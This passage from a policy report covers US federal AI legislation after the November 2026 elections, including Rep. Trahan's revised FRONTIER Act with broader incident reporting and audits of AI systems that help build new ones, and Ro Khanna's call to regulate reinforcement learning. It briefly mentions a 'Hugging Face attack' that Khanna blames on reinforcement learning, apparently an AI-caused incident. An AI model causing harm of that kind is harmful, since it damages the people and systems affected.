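The November 2026 elections made a federal minimum standard more likely. Democrats won both houses of Congress, and Representative Lori Trahan is reworking the FRONTIER Act so that it would override only weaker state laws, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Her version would also widen incident reporting and require audits of AI systems that help build new ones. Her Republican co-author has not agreed to the changes, and the Democrats' majorities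 are too small to override a presidential veto without Republican votes.

Ro Khanna, one of the California Democrats who opposed SB 1047, still thinks AI regulation is a federal matter. He told Mission Local that he wants a federal institute to regulate reinforcement learning, which he blames for the Hugging Face attack. This would regulate training itself, which is closer to SB 1047 than to anything the states have enacted since.
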